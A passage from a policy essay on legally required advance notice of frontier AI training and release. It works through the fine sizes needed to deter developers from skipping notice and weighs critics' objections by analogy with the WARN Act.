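| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | Up to $10 million a day | 9 hours |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3 per cent of yearly turnover | 11 days |

To deter a developer, the penalty has to exceed the developer's gain from breaking the rule, divided by the chance that it will have to pay. Suppose a new model would raise this developer's revenue by 10 per cent. Skipping a 21-day waiting period would bring in about $58 million more, while the Secure AI Act's minimum fine for those days would be $2.1 million. Even if only a tenth of the extra revenue were profit, the developer would gain about $5.8 million, which is more than the minimum fine.

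A public release is easy to detect, so a fine somewhat above the gain would be enough to deter it. The fine for internal use would have to be larger because internal use is easier to hide. If early internal use were also worth $58 million and the authority had a one-in-four chance of discovering it, the fine would have to exceed $230 million. This is about $11 million for each missing day of notice, or 40 per cent of the developer's daily revenue. The European maximum is high enough, but officials would have to be willing to impose most of it.

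A legislature could set fines as a share of revenue, or as a share of AI spending if the developer has little revenue. Lower fines would suffice where the law requires notice but no waiting period, because a developer that skips the notice gains secrecy but no time. Courts can reduce WARN penalties for an employer that reasonably believed it was complying, and an AI law should let them do the same while its definitions are new.

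### The case against mandatory notice

According to an early Cato Institute article, critics of the WARN Act argued that raising labour costs would send jobs overseas. Supporters replied that employers ignored the costs a closure imposed on the surrounding community, and that notice would make them bear some of those costs. Critics of AI notice can similarly argue that it would send research abroad. They can also point out that a developer may face larger burdens than paperwork, such as delaying a launch, paying lawyers to interpret vague terms, and explaining every change of plan to officials who know less about the model than its engineers do.

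Delay and uncertainty are serious burdens, but they come mostly from long waiting periods and unclear triggers. Plain notice of a planned step should cost little, as Commerce's estimate for its 2024 reporting rule suggested. The WARN rules also show how to handle changing plans. An employer can give a 14-day window instead of an exact date, and if it postpones the layoffs by less than 60 days, it only has to send an update explaining why. The same rules would suit training and release dates, which often slip.

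The objection that notice will turn into licensing is stronger, since critics say this happened to the voluntary arrangements of 2026 within weeks. The WARN Act is a counterexample, because 38 years after it passed, employers still do not need permission to close a plant. But Congress barred courts from stopping closures and gave no agency the power to enforce the Act, and the lack of an enforcer probably helps explain why so many employers ignored it.

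An AI law could keep the limit on stopping the step but let an authority fine developers who fail to give notice. Receiving notice would give the authority no power to delay or forbid anything. This would not fully satisfy the critics, because officials can use other laws, as they did with Fable 5. Critics can reasonably insist that the same statute also limit those other powers, as the FRONTIER Act partly would.
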